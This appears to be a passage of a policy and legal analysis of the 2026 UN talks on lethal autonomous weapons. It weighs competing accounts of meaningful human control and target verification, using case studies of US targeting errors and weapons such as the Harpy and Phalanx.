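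The ICRC urged states to adopt the draft and start negotiating a treaty from it, without making its support conditional on either proposal. Brazil, speaking for 39 parties including France, Germany and Pakistan, also called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Algeria took the same position on behalf of the African parties.

### What the group removed in the last week

The revised draft that in den Bosch circulated on 3 September omitted the paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that some of them could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Australia, Japan and Ukraine had supported the paragraph's purpose or accepted its wording, but wanted more work on how it would operate. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted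 the deletion. Germany said it would still treat the issue as part of any future negotiation.

The revised draft also dropped explainability, but kept the other three terms. Debate then centred on whether they should stay.

The US delegation said that the clauses on testing, training and bias no longer made their purpose clear, which it saw as compliance with IHL. It was willing to rework most of them, but it objected to the terms used in the clause on predictability and preferred to delete it. Israel agreed and, according to the United Nations transcript, said it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to IHL. It was especially concerned about "traceable".

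Turkey instead asked for a qualifier on "predictable". The new draft required weapons to be "adequately" reliable but had no such qualifier for predictability. Turkey argued that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and that nobody could guarantee it for a human operator either.

Turkey made a fair point about the drafting, but the wording was easy to fix. Pakistan replied that it was not seeking absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier. Australia, Singapore and Japan had backed words such as "adequately" or "sufficiently" the day before. The American and Israeli objection was harder to meet because the group had no agreed definitions. The United Kingdom, which was willing to keep some of the clause, also noted that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments used them widely.

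Supporters of the clause argued that the law already depends on these ideas. Switzerland asked how a force could comply with IHL, for instance by estimating harm to civilians, if it could not predict the effects of its weapons. Pakistan did not see how anyone could ensure accountability without traceability. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with large numbers of drones, had called the clause "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user wants a weapon to be predictable and reliable.

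Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text contains none of the four terms. It also reports that the text no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations, and that its scope was narrowed from international law to IHL. It says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support.

The effect of deleting predictability depends on what the remaining text covers. On 2 September, researchers from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security had argued that other clauses already contained most of the substance. According to the United Nations transcript, they said that anticipating a weapon's effects essentially means predicting them, and that the clauses on testing covered reliability. They found that the rest of the text covered traceability least, and proposed that states keep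 records such as operational logs.

In den Bosch has since said the adopted report requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. That keeps some of what the supporters of predictability wanted. Traceability appears to be the greater loss, because the requirement does not oblige anyone to keep the data that would show why a weapon struck the wrong target. The US Senate committee's draft defence bill would require such records for American weapons.

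Russia opposed the clause requiring states to take the prohibitions and other measures into account when designing and developing weapons, as well as when using them. It called the clause redundant, saying that governments already do this at national level. It also asked why the clause should cover only the group's latest work and not its earlier conclusions. Russia proposed adding elsewhere in the text language from the group's 2019 report about considering risks, including unintended engagements and loss of control, during design, development, testing and deployment.

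Brazil answered that design is the most critical phase, because it determines whether a force can comply later. Pakistan said that if the clause was redundant, keeping it would do little harm. South Korea suggested replacing it with Russia's 2019 language, which would have kept a reference to design. Brazil's argument is strong for several of the measures in the table. A commander cannot order a drone to self-destruct, or stop it from changing its own targets, if engineers did not build in those functions. Most of the requirements in US policy apply at the design stage.

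The December text had included only a brief reference to ethics, a request that the chain of command give "due regard" to ethical considerations. The Holy See wanted the group to look beyond IHL because it believed no algorithm could make war morally acceptable. The United States wanted each measure to serve compliance with IHL, and Switzerland replied that voluntary measures could reasonably go further. Because IHL applies only in armed conflict, narrowing the scope to IHL also means the text offers little guidance on police use of these weapons, which worries the ICRC.

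### Arguments over verbs

Delegations spent much of their remaining time on small wording changes. Russia wanted the text to say that certain weapons "must not be used" rather than that "it is prohibited" to use them, and to change "should" to "are encouraged to" in several recommendations. Norway conceded that the two phrases for the prohibition meant more or less the same thing, but argued that a future treaty needed a clear prohibition to build on. Ireland and Switzerland resisted "are encouraged to" because "should" was already weak.

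The United States accepted "must" only where it believed a legal obligation already existed. It preferred "need to" for investigating incidents. Turkey objected to wording on legal reviews that came from Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined.

These objections may have been to mandatory wording rather than to the practices themselves. The US delegation said it could not accept a clause on reviewing weapons after modification, yet the Pentagon's own directive requires a new senior review after a substantial change. The US government can rewrite or waive its directive at any time, but other states could later cite an international text that uses "must" to argue that the practice is a legal duty.

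### Who decides what counts as control?

The central phrase also changed during the final session, from "human judgement and control" in the December text to "control and human judgement". The United Kingdom supported the new order, saying that only humans exercise judgement, while states put measures of control in place over their systems. The African parties preferred that judgement come first and inform how control is exercised. Greece also preferred the original order but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to the United Nations transcript.

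If "human" describes only judgement, a state might count a timer or a software boundary as control, even when nobody is watching the weapon. The Nottingham researchers asked the group to put "human" back in front of "control" partly for this reason. But the British view also reflects how these weapons work. The group itself characterises them as able to select and engage targets without human intervention, so much of the control over them has to come from limits that people set earlier.

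Sri Lanka objected to another addition, the words "as feasible" in a paragraph on exercising human judgement. It feared that a force in intense fighting could say that monitoring its weapons was not feasible and keep using them unmonitored. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, warned that governments could read the measures as a list of options to choose from.

Russia's position comes close to that reading. Russia considers human control important for compliance with IHL, but says states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and believes autonomous weapons could have significant advantages for complying with IHL.

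According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last day of the session that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposes treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

Turkey's position on constant control is well supported. None of the measures in the December text requires such control, and a text that did would rule out the weapons it is meant to regulate. Russia's claim is broader. If every government chooses its own form of control, other states have little basis for objecting to a government that chooses almost no control.

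Austria wants a treaty partly for that reason. It told the preparatory meeting in September that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. The British, Chinese and French definitions have each excluded the Harpy at some point, which suggests that this concern is realistic. Austria was also disappointed with the report and complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. It still supported the text as a basis for negotiation, and argued that another mandate for discussion alone would not settle the remaining disputes.

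### The November Review Conference

The GGE could only make recommendations. It asked the parties to use their five-yearly Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, to endorse its set of elements and decide what should happen next.

By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, formally proposed negotiating a binding agreement.

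The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, and the instrument could still be a binding protocol.

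Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also quotes her as saying the path to such an instrument was "still open". The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity and urged them to act on an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

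The CCW needs consensus, so if the talks stay there, any party can prevent the new instrument from becoming binding. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons outside the CCW would be counterproductive.

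## At which stage should human control be exercised?

The parties to the CCW agree that people must exercise control and judgement over autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed when. Some campaigners want a person to control each attack. Military researchers often count the whole targeting process as human control. Others would rely on limits that commanders place on the weapon and its surroundings, or vary the requirement according to the weapon and its task. These positions lead to different rules for ordinary weapons, such as a drone that hunts military vehicles along a road for half an hour.

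### A person for every attack

Article 36, a British campaign group, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the phrase caught on partly because it was vague, which let governments agree that people should control autonomous weapons without agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous.

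Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper with Richard Moyes of Article 36, gives the phrase more content. The paper has two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And someone who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Control therefore requires:

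- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the place
- a person who acts while that information is still current, and some means of timely intervention
- people who will answer for the result

The individual attack is chosen as the unit of control because Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff takes this to mean that commanders must exercise judgement attack by attack, at the tactical level. A general who orders a campaign cannot do this for them without knowing what is near each target. An autonomous weapon would therefore need a new order from a person before each new attack. If "attack" came to cover ever larger areas and longer periods, a commander could comply with the law while knowing almost nothing about the places the weapon would strike.

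Nobody has settled where one attack ends. Roff concedes that a single attack can include several strikes on several objects, and that it is unclear how close together the strikes must be or how long they may take. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air University paper, Cook calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless it is refined, and proposes a test based partly on time and geography.

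Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, avoids this problem by asking what the person does instead of where the attack ends. His 2018 paper for the GGE, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts research on how people supervise machines into a five-level scale.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target, selects it and starts the attack | Ideal |
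| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable, because people tend to trust the suggestion |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable, because the attack goes ahead by default |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

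Sharkey accepts level 2 but rejects level 3, although a person has the final say in both, because of the psychology of fast and slow thinking. People thinking fast settle on one explanation and ignore missing evidence. Someone who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. A single suggestion from a computer, as at level 3, encourages this kind of thinking, and experiments on automation bias support this concern. Sharkey has a similar worry about level 2 if the software ranks its suggestions, because a hurried operator may just take the top one.

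Level 4 is also open to a legal objection. IHL contains presumptions that protect civilians in cases of doubt, whereas a veto system attacks unless somebody raises a doubt in time.

Even when a person selects the target, Sharkey wants the commander or operator to be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, notice and react to changes since the planning, have enough time to think, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

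The main problem with this scale is that it would forbid weapons that hardly anyone wants to ban. A Phalanx crew can only veto an attack, so the scale would forbid the gun, although a crew under missile attack has no time to do more. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this criticism of strict uniform rules in general, and point out that no one has disputed the lawfulness of using the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Taken literally, Sharkey's conditions would also exclude much conventional artillery, since a crew can't call back a shell after firing it.

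### The wider loop

The Dutch government took almost the opposite view. Under its "wider loop" approach, commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. They decide what to strike, which weapon to use and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. After launch, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself.

The best argument for this approach starts from what the law requires. Roorda points out that no rule of IHL requires a weapon to be able to tell soldiers from civilians or to judge proportionality. The law is concerned with the effects of the attack, so even a crude weapon can be lawful if a commander uses it in the right place. Before the last moment at which anyone can influence the outcome, the person in charge should consider:

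- the situation at that moment
- how the weapon is likely to behave
- how the situation could change before the weapon strikes
- how accurate the intelligence is
- what the law and the commander's orders require

A commander who still has doubts can shrink the search area, shorten the mission, gather more intelligence, restrict the weapon to targets that do not resemble civilian objects, or call off the attack. Roorda notes that, paradoxically, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one because they understand less about how it will respond.

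Ekelhof (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, after attending targeting courses, exercises and wargames and speaking to more than fifty military practitioners. In NATO's targeting process, many of the decisions that determine what a force will strike come before anyone has chosen a weapon, so a debate about the weapon alone will miss them.

A rule that applies only at the moment of attack will also miss much of the software used in targeting, which is a serious gap. Programs that sort drone video or label activity as hostile can influence which targets reach the approved list, even though they never fire anything. An operator might approve every shot and still have little control if the software has already filtered out the evidence against shooting. Ekelhof therefore warns that automation at one point in the chain can limit the control of people further along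 it.

Ekelhof's study mainly covers deliberate targeting, where staff have time to plan, although much of it also applies to dynamic targeting. It excludes self-defence weapons, such as the Phalanx, because crews do not go through an elaborate targeting process before using them. The argument for the wider loop is therefore strongest for planned strikes.

### What went wrong in Afghanistan and Iraq

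CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, examined whether having a person at the trigger protects civilians. It drew on earlier analyses of about 16 years of US operations, mostly in Afghanistan and Iraq. It described three incidents that harmed civilians and three friendly-fire incidents, then looked at what happened when forces changed their procedures.

People made serious mistakes in all six incidents. In Kunar province in May 2011, US soldiers saw four figures who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on a ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for the previous week, and one of the figures appeared to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack. The figures were girls cutting grass for their animals with sickles. The attack killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17.

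In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator drone followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Its crew believed the vehicles were a threat to a US team on the ground, even though the vehicles had moved some 12 kilometres away. Imagery analysts in another location told the crew that children were present, but this information never reached the people deciding whether to attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

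In the other incident involving civilians, which was similar to the one in Kunar, a sniper mistook an object a farmer was carrying for a weapon and killed him. According to CNA, such misidentifications caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan.

The three friendly-fire incidents happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where fratricide accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties. Near Basra, two pilots saw orange markings on a convoy and asked whether friendly vehicles were nearby. Their controller wrongly said there were none, so they decided the markings were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. At Nasiriyah, pilots killed at least ten US marines after being similarly misinformed. In the third incident, a Patriot air-defence system misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. Its operator switched the system to "operate"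 without checking the track, and it fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot.

CNA argues that forces can prevent more of these mistakes by acting earlier. In the Patriot case, planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and nobody had reconciled the Patriot's data with data from an early-warning aircraft that had correctly identified the jet as friendly.

In Afghanistan, the NATO-led force changed its procedures after an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009 that killed at least 26 civilians by US estimates. It began to study normal civilian activity before operations and to position snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. These changes left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent loss of effectiveness and no increase in its own casualties.

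A comparison of drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan also supports looking beyond the weapon. People controlled the drones remotely and decided when to fire. The drones had good cameras and precise weapons, but their rate of civilian-casualty incidents was ten times that of crewed aircraft. CNA attributes this partly to a complex command structure and poor information sharing, and cautions that the finding applies only to that period and setting.

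CNA concludes that a narrow focus on the trigger pull will not adequately protect civilians. The evidence supports this if "narrow" means relying on the trigger pull alone. It does not show that the person at the trigger is dispensable, for several reasons:

- CNA chose incidents that had gone wrong. They cannot show how often a soldier looked again and held fire.
- In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear. A human at the trigger made a terrible mistake, but also ended it.
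- The Afghan reforms gave soldiers better information and more alternatives. They did not take the final decision away from them.
- Only the Patriot had much autonomy in firing, so the cases reveal little about how an unsupervised weapon would have done.

The fall in casualties is also hard to attribute to any one change. NATO's new directives in 2007 and 2008 had not solved the problem, and the later effort combined better planning with training and strong pressure from the commander, General Stanley McChrystal.

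Sharkey uses the Patriot system's friendly-fire record to show why giving an operator a short time to veto an attack is not enough, while CNA uses the Patriot incident to show how much went wrong before the operator had to act. Both points seem right, and a regulator would want to fix both the short veto and the earlier failures.

### The missile that nobody can recall

Evidence that planning matters does not show that planning is enough, and Amoroso and Tamburrini think the Dutch approach is too permissive. It can work for known targets that staff have mapped in advance, but it helps little with targets that appear unexpectedly. It also places no restraint on the weapon after launch. The state still owes civilians a duty of care, but none of its agents can act on that duty as events unfold.

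Amoroso and Tamburrini's main example in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* is the Harpy NG, a version of the radar-hunting Harpy that can search for up to nine hours. During that time, an enemy could move a mobile radar from an empty field to a site beside a school. The paper also cites a 2019 ICRC statement that the "wider loop" concept does not adequately capture the human control that IHL requires.

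Supporters can reply that commanders already depend on planning whenever they fire a missile that nobody can recall. Roorda gives the example of a cruise missile that operators can no longer re-programme in flight. At that point, only the earlier planning protects a civilian who walks up to the target, yet armed forces do not usually regard such missiles as outside human control.

This is a good reply to the claim that control must always continue until impact, but it works less well for weapons that search for their targets. Planners of a cruise missile strike can study one building and estimate what may change there during the flight. Before launching a Harpy NG, planners would have to do this for every place where a radar might appear over nine hours. Roorda recognises this problem in advising limits on area and duration. Planning can be enough, but only if the weapon could encounter few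 enough situations for the planners to assess them.

Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that armed forces see this difference too. The Brimstone can search for targets inside a "kill box" that its operator designates. An early version worked only in this mode, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser. Even a military with an established planning process, then, still wanted a person to choose the target in that war. This does not prove that the original missile was unlawful, because rules of engagement can be stricter than the law.

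### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

A 2020 report by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and the ICRC tries to make such restrictions the basis of control. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, start from the problem that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place. They recommend combining three kinds of limit:

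- Limits on the weapon's use restrict its tasks, targets, area, duration and effects, or provide a way to deactivate it. For example, a commander could let a radar hunter search for only twenty minutes.
- Limits on the environment keep the weapon away from civilians, or civilians away from the weapon. A navy could use it only on an empty stretch of sea, or an army could close a road while it operates.
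- Limits through human-machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary, as a Phalanx crew can.

Combining these limits makes sense because each has gaps. A time limit does not protect a school inside the search area. Closing a road to civilians does not protect friendly troops driving along it. A supervisor cannot intervene if the enemy jams the radio link. Boulanin and colleagues argue that, together, the limits must give the user reasonable certainty about the effects of an attack and the ability to restrict them as IHL requires. Ethical concerns may justify stricter limits on weapons that target people.

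One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide which stage counts as "selecting" a target. The limits also do not depend on a particular technology, so they can apply equally to an old radar-guided gun and a new drone that learns. Some limits are also easy to check afterwards. For example, an investigator could find out whether a commander set a time limit much more easily than whether an operator really thought before pressing a button.

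The campaigners who popularised control over individual attacks have moved in this direction. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) combines bans on some weapons, including those that target people, with duties to understand the others and to control when, where and for how long they operate. The UN's December 2025 text has similar limits.

The main objection is that limits can restrict a machine's choices without letting a person make them. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this "boxed autonomy" only if the area is small enough and the time short enough that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human operator. A few minutes over a known group of tanks might qualify, but nine hours over a city would not. Between these extremes, the answer depends largely on what a commander considers reasonably certain. Limits on the environment can also be hard to enforce, since an army can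 close a road behind its own lines much more easily than behind the enemy's.

### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, want the required level of human control to vary with the weapon and its use, but they do not want each government to set that level for itself.

Amoroso and Tamburrini begin with three jobs that people must do. Someone has to catch errors that the machine's own safeguards miss. Someone must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility if the weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. And a human being, as a moral agent, must make the decisions that affect people's lives. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale to describe how much control these jobs require. At their level 4, a person supervises the weapon and can override it, and the definition doesn't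 mention a restricted time to veto. At level 5, the weapon pursues goals that people set during planning or activation, without further human involvement.

Their default is that a person must choose the target, either directly or from several that software suggests (levels 1 and 2). States can depart from this only by agreeing internationally on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles and operates in a structured enough environment, then it is enough for a person to supervise it and be able to override it.

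Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest the following guidance for writing these rules:

- Approval of the machine's selection (level 3) can be enough for targets that people already chose during planning. The operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
- Approval can also be enough against people or occupied vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or some deserts. Someone must still check whether the people there are wounded or surrendering.
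- Supervision with a veto (level 4) is acceptable only for purely defensive weapons that fire at objects.
- Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of levels 1 and 2.
- Full autonomy (level 5) is unacceptable unless the limits on time and space are extremely tight.

A weapon's level can depend on how people use it. If an operator identifies a line of enemy tanks and fires several missiles that coordinate to avoid hitting the same one, Amoroso and Tamburrini place this at level 1, because a person chose the tanks, even though the missiles divided the tanks among themselves. A Brimstone missile searching a kill box does not qualify, since no person chose the vehicle it hits. They call this case borderline but would not make an exception for it.

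This scheme has a clear advantage over Sharkey's because it can accommodate the Phalanx. It also restricts new kinds of weapons more strictly than general limits would, because the default applies to anything states have not explicitly allowed. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer this to leaving exceptions up to national weapons reviews, which can differ between countries and change over time.

But the scheme depends on states agreeing on the exceptions, and in September 2026 the CCW parties could not even agree to keep the word "predictable" in a non-binding text. Until states agreed on an exception for missile defence, the default would forbid the Phalanx's automatic mode. Countries that rely on such guns would have little reason to join a treaty that did not already include the exceptions they needed.

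The exceptions are also a problem, because Level 3 relies on the kind of approval that Sharkey considers unreliable. Amoroso and Tamburrini respond that operators need training to resist automation bias, and that the weapon must give them understandable information and reasons for its suggestions. In 2019 they acknowledged that deep neural networks were mostly unable to do this. They also recognised that defence against a sudden mass attack may be too fast for any human to follow, and suggested a special regime for it. A human veto may have little practical effect in those conditions.

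### Thirty minutes over a road

Suppose a commander expects enemy armoured vehicles on a five-kilometre stretch of road. The commander sends a drone with two missiles to patrol it for 30 minutes, looking for vehicles that match a target profile. The drone could strike with nobody watching, strike unless an operator vetoes the attack, or show the operator the vehicles it finds and wait for the operator to choose.

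| Approach | Nobody watching | Operator can veto | Operator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of each attack (Roff) | Doubtful without some means of timely intervention | Possible for a single attack, if the commander knows the road | Yes, with good information |
| Sharkey's levels (Sharkey) | No | No | Yes, with time to deliberate |
| Wider loop (Roorda) | Yes, if planning shows that the effects should be lawful | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
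| Combined limits (Boulanin and colleagues) | Only if the other limits make the effects reasonably certain | Easier to justify | Easiest to justify |
| Default and exceptions (Amoroso and Tamburrini) | No | No | Yes |

For Roff, much depends on whether the patrol counts as one attack. If the drone hits one vehicle in the third minute and another 25 minutes later at the far end of the road, these could easily count as two attacks, and the drone would then need a new order before the second. The text of the law does not settle the question, so two commanders could reach different answers in good faith.

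Under the wider loop, the commander would have to study the traffic before launch. Suppose a bus full of villagers normally passes at about the twentieth minute. The commander could end the patrol after fifteen minutes, or wait until the bus has gone. But if the bus is early and stops beside an armoured vehicle, an unsupervised drone may fire anyway. An operator with a veto would at least have a chance to stop the strike.

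Under Boulanin and colleagues' limits, the commander would deal with the bus in several ways at once. Troops could close the road if they controlled both ends, the drone could be set to attack only a specific type of armoured vehicle, and an operator could watch the video. If the enemy jammed the video link, the commander would have to judge whether the remaining limits still made the effects reasonably certain, which they probably would not on a busy road.

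Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would apply because the drone is on the offensive, loiters, and attacks occupied vehicles that nobody identified before launch. Moving the patrol to an empty desert might justify an exception, but a person would still have to approve each target. If the commander had already identified a particular column and told the drone to attack only those vehicles, the attack would instead count as level 1, because a person had chosen the targets.

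All of these approaches would allow the drone to find vehicles and an operator to choose among them, but this would not make the attack safe. In Uruzgan, a drone crew watched vehicles for hours and still misidentified the people inside. The operator would also need a reliable way to hear from an analyst who had seen children, which the team in Uruzgan lacked.

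## Can target selection be separated from the stages around it?

Target selection is a series of choices, and with any autonomous weapon people make some of them and the machine makes others, so a rule that reserves "selection" for humans is hard to apply. A person's choice of a particular object, or a particular group of objects, before launching the weapon can be separated fairly well from the rest. In September 2026, the UN expert group used whether a person had made that choice to describe which weapons its text covers. That test is much less useful for deciding who must check a target, or how carefully.

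### Selection as filtering

To select is to choose among alternatives, using some criteria. In NATO's targeting process staff do this again and again, so Sari describes target selection as a series of filters, each of which shrinks the pool of candidates. The filters are of different kinds:

- Political filters determine which sets of targets staff may consider at all.
- Operational filters rank candidates by how much they contribute to the enemy's operations and how practical it would be to strike them.
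- Intelligence filters remove candidates about which analysts know too little.
- Legal filters remove objects that are not military objectives, and later those whose destruction would cause excessive harm to civilians.
- Informational filters check that a strike fits the alliance's approved messaging.

Staff apply several of these more than once.

In principle a machine could take over any of this work. The most extreme of the three possibilities Sari considers is a weapon that carries out the whole process, from discovering a target to validating it. No fielded weapon can do that, because it would need the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters and the ability to judge how far to trust a source. The usual counterexample is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition reportedly used in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability.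 Sari replies that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the munition developed and validated its own targets.

At the other extreme, a weapon strikes one object that people have already chosen. A missile fired at a known radar may use its seeker to improve its aim, but it does not select the target. Sari also puts landmines at this extreme, because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing alternatives. The ICRC disagrees and counts mines as simple autonomous weapons.

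The weapons that matter most for regulation are in between. People choose a category, such as hostile air-defence radars, and the weapon searches for members of it. Before a Harpy is launched, for example, people decide which emissions identify a hostile radar and store them in a library. In flight, the weapon compares the emissions it detects with that library and selects one radar to attack. Identification and selection are therefore each partly human and partly automatic. It is true both that the commander selected the target and that the weapon did, because the commander chose the category and the weapon chose the particular radar.

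### Four parts of checking a target

This division of labour affects the duty under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari breaks the duty into four elements:

1. **Information gathering.** The attacker collects evidence about the object and its surroundings.
2. **Reliability assessment.** The attacker judges how far to trust that evidence, which may be old, mistaken or planted by the enemy.
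3. **Legal characterisation.** The attacker decides whether the object qualifies as a military objective, and whether any other rule protects it.
4. **Individuation.** The attacker confirms that the object about to be hit is the one to which the other three elements apply.

Article 57 states only the third expressly. Sari infers the others from the word "verify", the drafting history and national military manuals.

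Individuation, or deciding whether a particular object belongs to a class of targets, matters most for autonomous weapons. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, the shape on a sensor still has to be identified as a launcher or a lorry. Appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar approach in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. They required attacks to be assessed case by case and did not accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful.

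In a planned NATO strike, no single stage completes all four elements. Analysts gather the information, quality control tests it, and validation settles the legal question. But validation applies to the target as described in a file, perhaps weeks before the attack. Nobody connects that description to a real object until the attacking unit positively identifies the object in front of it.

### Why launch is too early

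When a commander launches a Harpy, there may be no particular radar to verify yet. Sari concludes that the commander cannot complete the duty to verify the target at that point. The weapon has to perform the last part of that duty, which continues until it does.

Other precautions depend on the same step. For example, nobody can finish the proportionality assessment before the weapon has found its radar. Article 57 also requires an attacker choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage to attack the one expected to endanger civilians least. If a weapon finds two radars and selects one, it makes that choice in practice.

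The ICRC, by contrast, wants people to assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon, because nobody intervenes afterwards. It holds that the law requires human beings to determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to a machine. Assessing every strike beforehand is practical only with tight limits on targets, area and duration.

Sari thinks this position implies that no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, because it allows only people to perform the legal parts of verification, and one of those parts is impossible before the weapon has found something. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most governments do not. Sari would therefore drop the claim that machines may never make legal assessments. A weapon that holds its fire when a match is too uncertain gives effect to the rule that protects civilians in cases of doubt, even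 though no person applies the rule at that moment. But if a person could feasibly check the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible would require a person to do it, other things being equal.

The argument works well against an absolute ban on delegation but is weaker against the ICRC's practical advice. The duty belongs to people, and once they have released a weapon they cannot recall, they can do nothing more to fulfil it. They still have to decide before launch whether the weapon will perform the last element well enough. The ICRC could also reply that "everything feasible" has never meant certainty, so a commander who has carefully assessed a small, well-understood area may have done all that the law requires.

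The ICRC and Sari differ most over places where people cannot foresee conditions in detail. Under the ICRC's approach, a commander who cannot anticipate the possible strikes should not launch the weapon. Sari would sometimes allow the launch, provided the weapon itself can verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

Proportionality is still a problem, and Sari sees three ways to handle it after launch. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, which would slow the attack. It could make the assessment itself, but there is almost universal agreement that current AI cannot make the value judgements involved. Or engineers could program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This is technically easier but makes the weapon less useful, and a weapon that must also avoid any risk to civilian buildings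 and vehicles might rarely attack.

### A radar hunter and a bomb that recognises shapes

Weapons differ greatly in how much of the verification duty they perform. Sari compares two configurations based on real ones, the Harpy and one that uses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. Its manufacturer, Rafael, says the bomb learns what a type of target looks like before the strike and recognises it with a camera.

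In the bomb's standard use, the pilot chooses a target type and assigns a target to each weapon. Rafael has said that the user's own policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack something else. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, ranks the targets it finds and divides its attack among them.

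| Element | Harpy | SPICE-250 type, as Sari imagines it |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The weapon detects radar emissions in its area | The weapon searches with a camera |
| Reliability assessment | The weapon compares each emission with its library, to a level of certainty that people set | The weapon compares each object with learned features, to a level of certainty that people set |
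| Legal characterisation | People approve the category of hostile radars before launch | People approve several categories before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms the radar by its emission and attacks at once | The weapon classifies an object, may rank it against others, and tracks it until impact |

People and machines divide the four elements in the same way in both columns, but the machine's part is harder in the second. A hostile radar's emission is the feature that defines the Harpy's target category, but a camera has to rely on features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, such as the outline of a gun on tracks. If construction machinery has a similar outline, the bomb may apply the right category to the wrong object. The bomb must also keep tracking the same object between recognising it and hitting it. If it could adjust its own target profile or certainty threshold,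 it would begin to change the legal decision that people made before launch.

A rule that allowed machines to "individuate" targets would therefore permit two very different levels of risk.

### What "identify" would leave out

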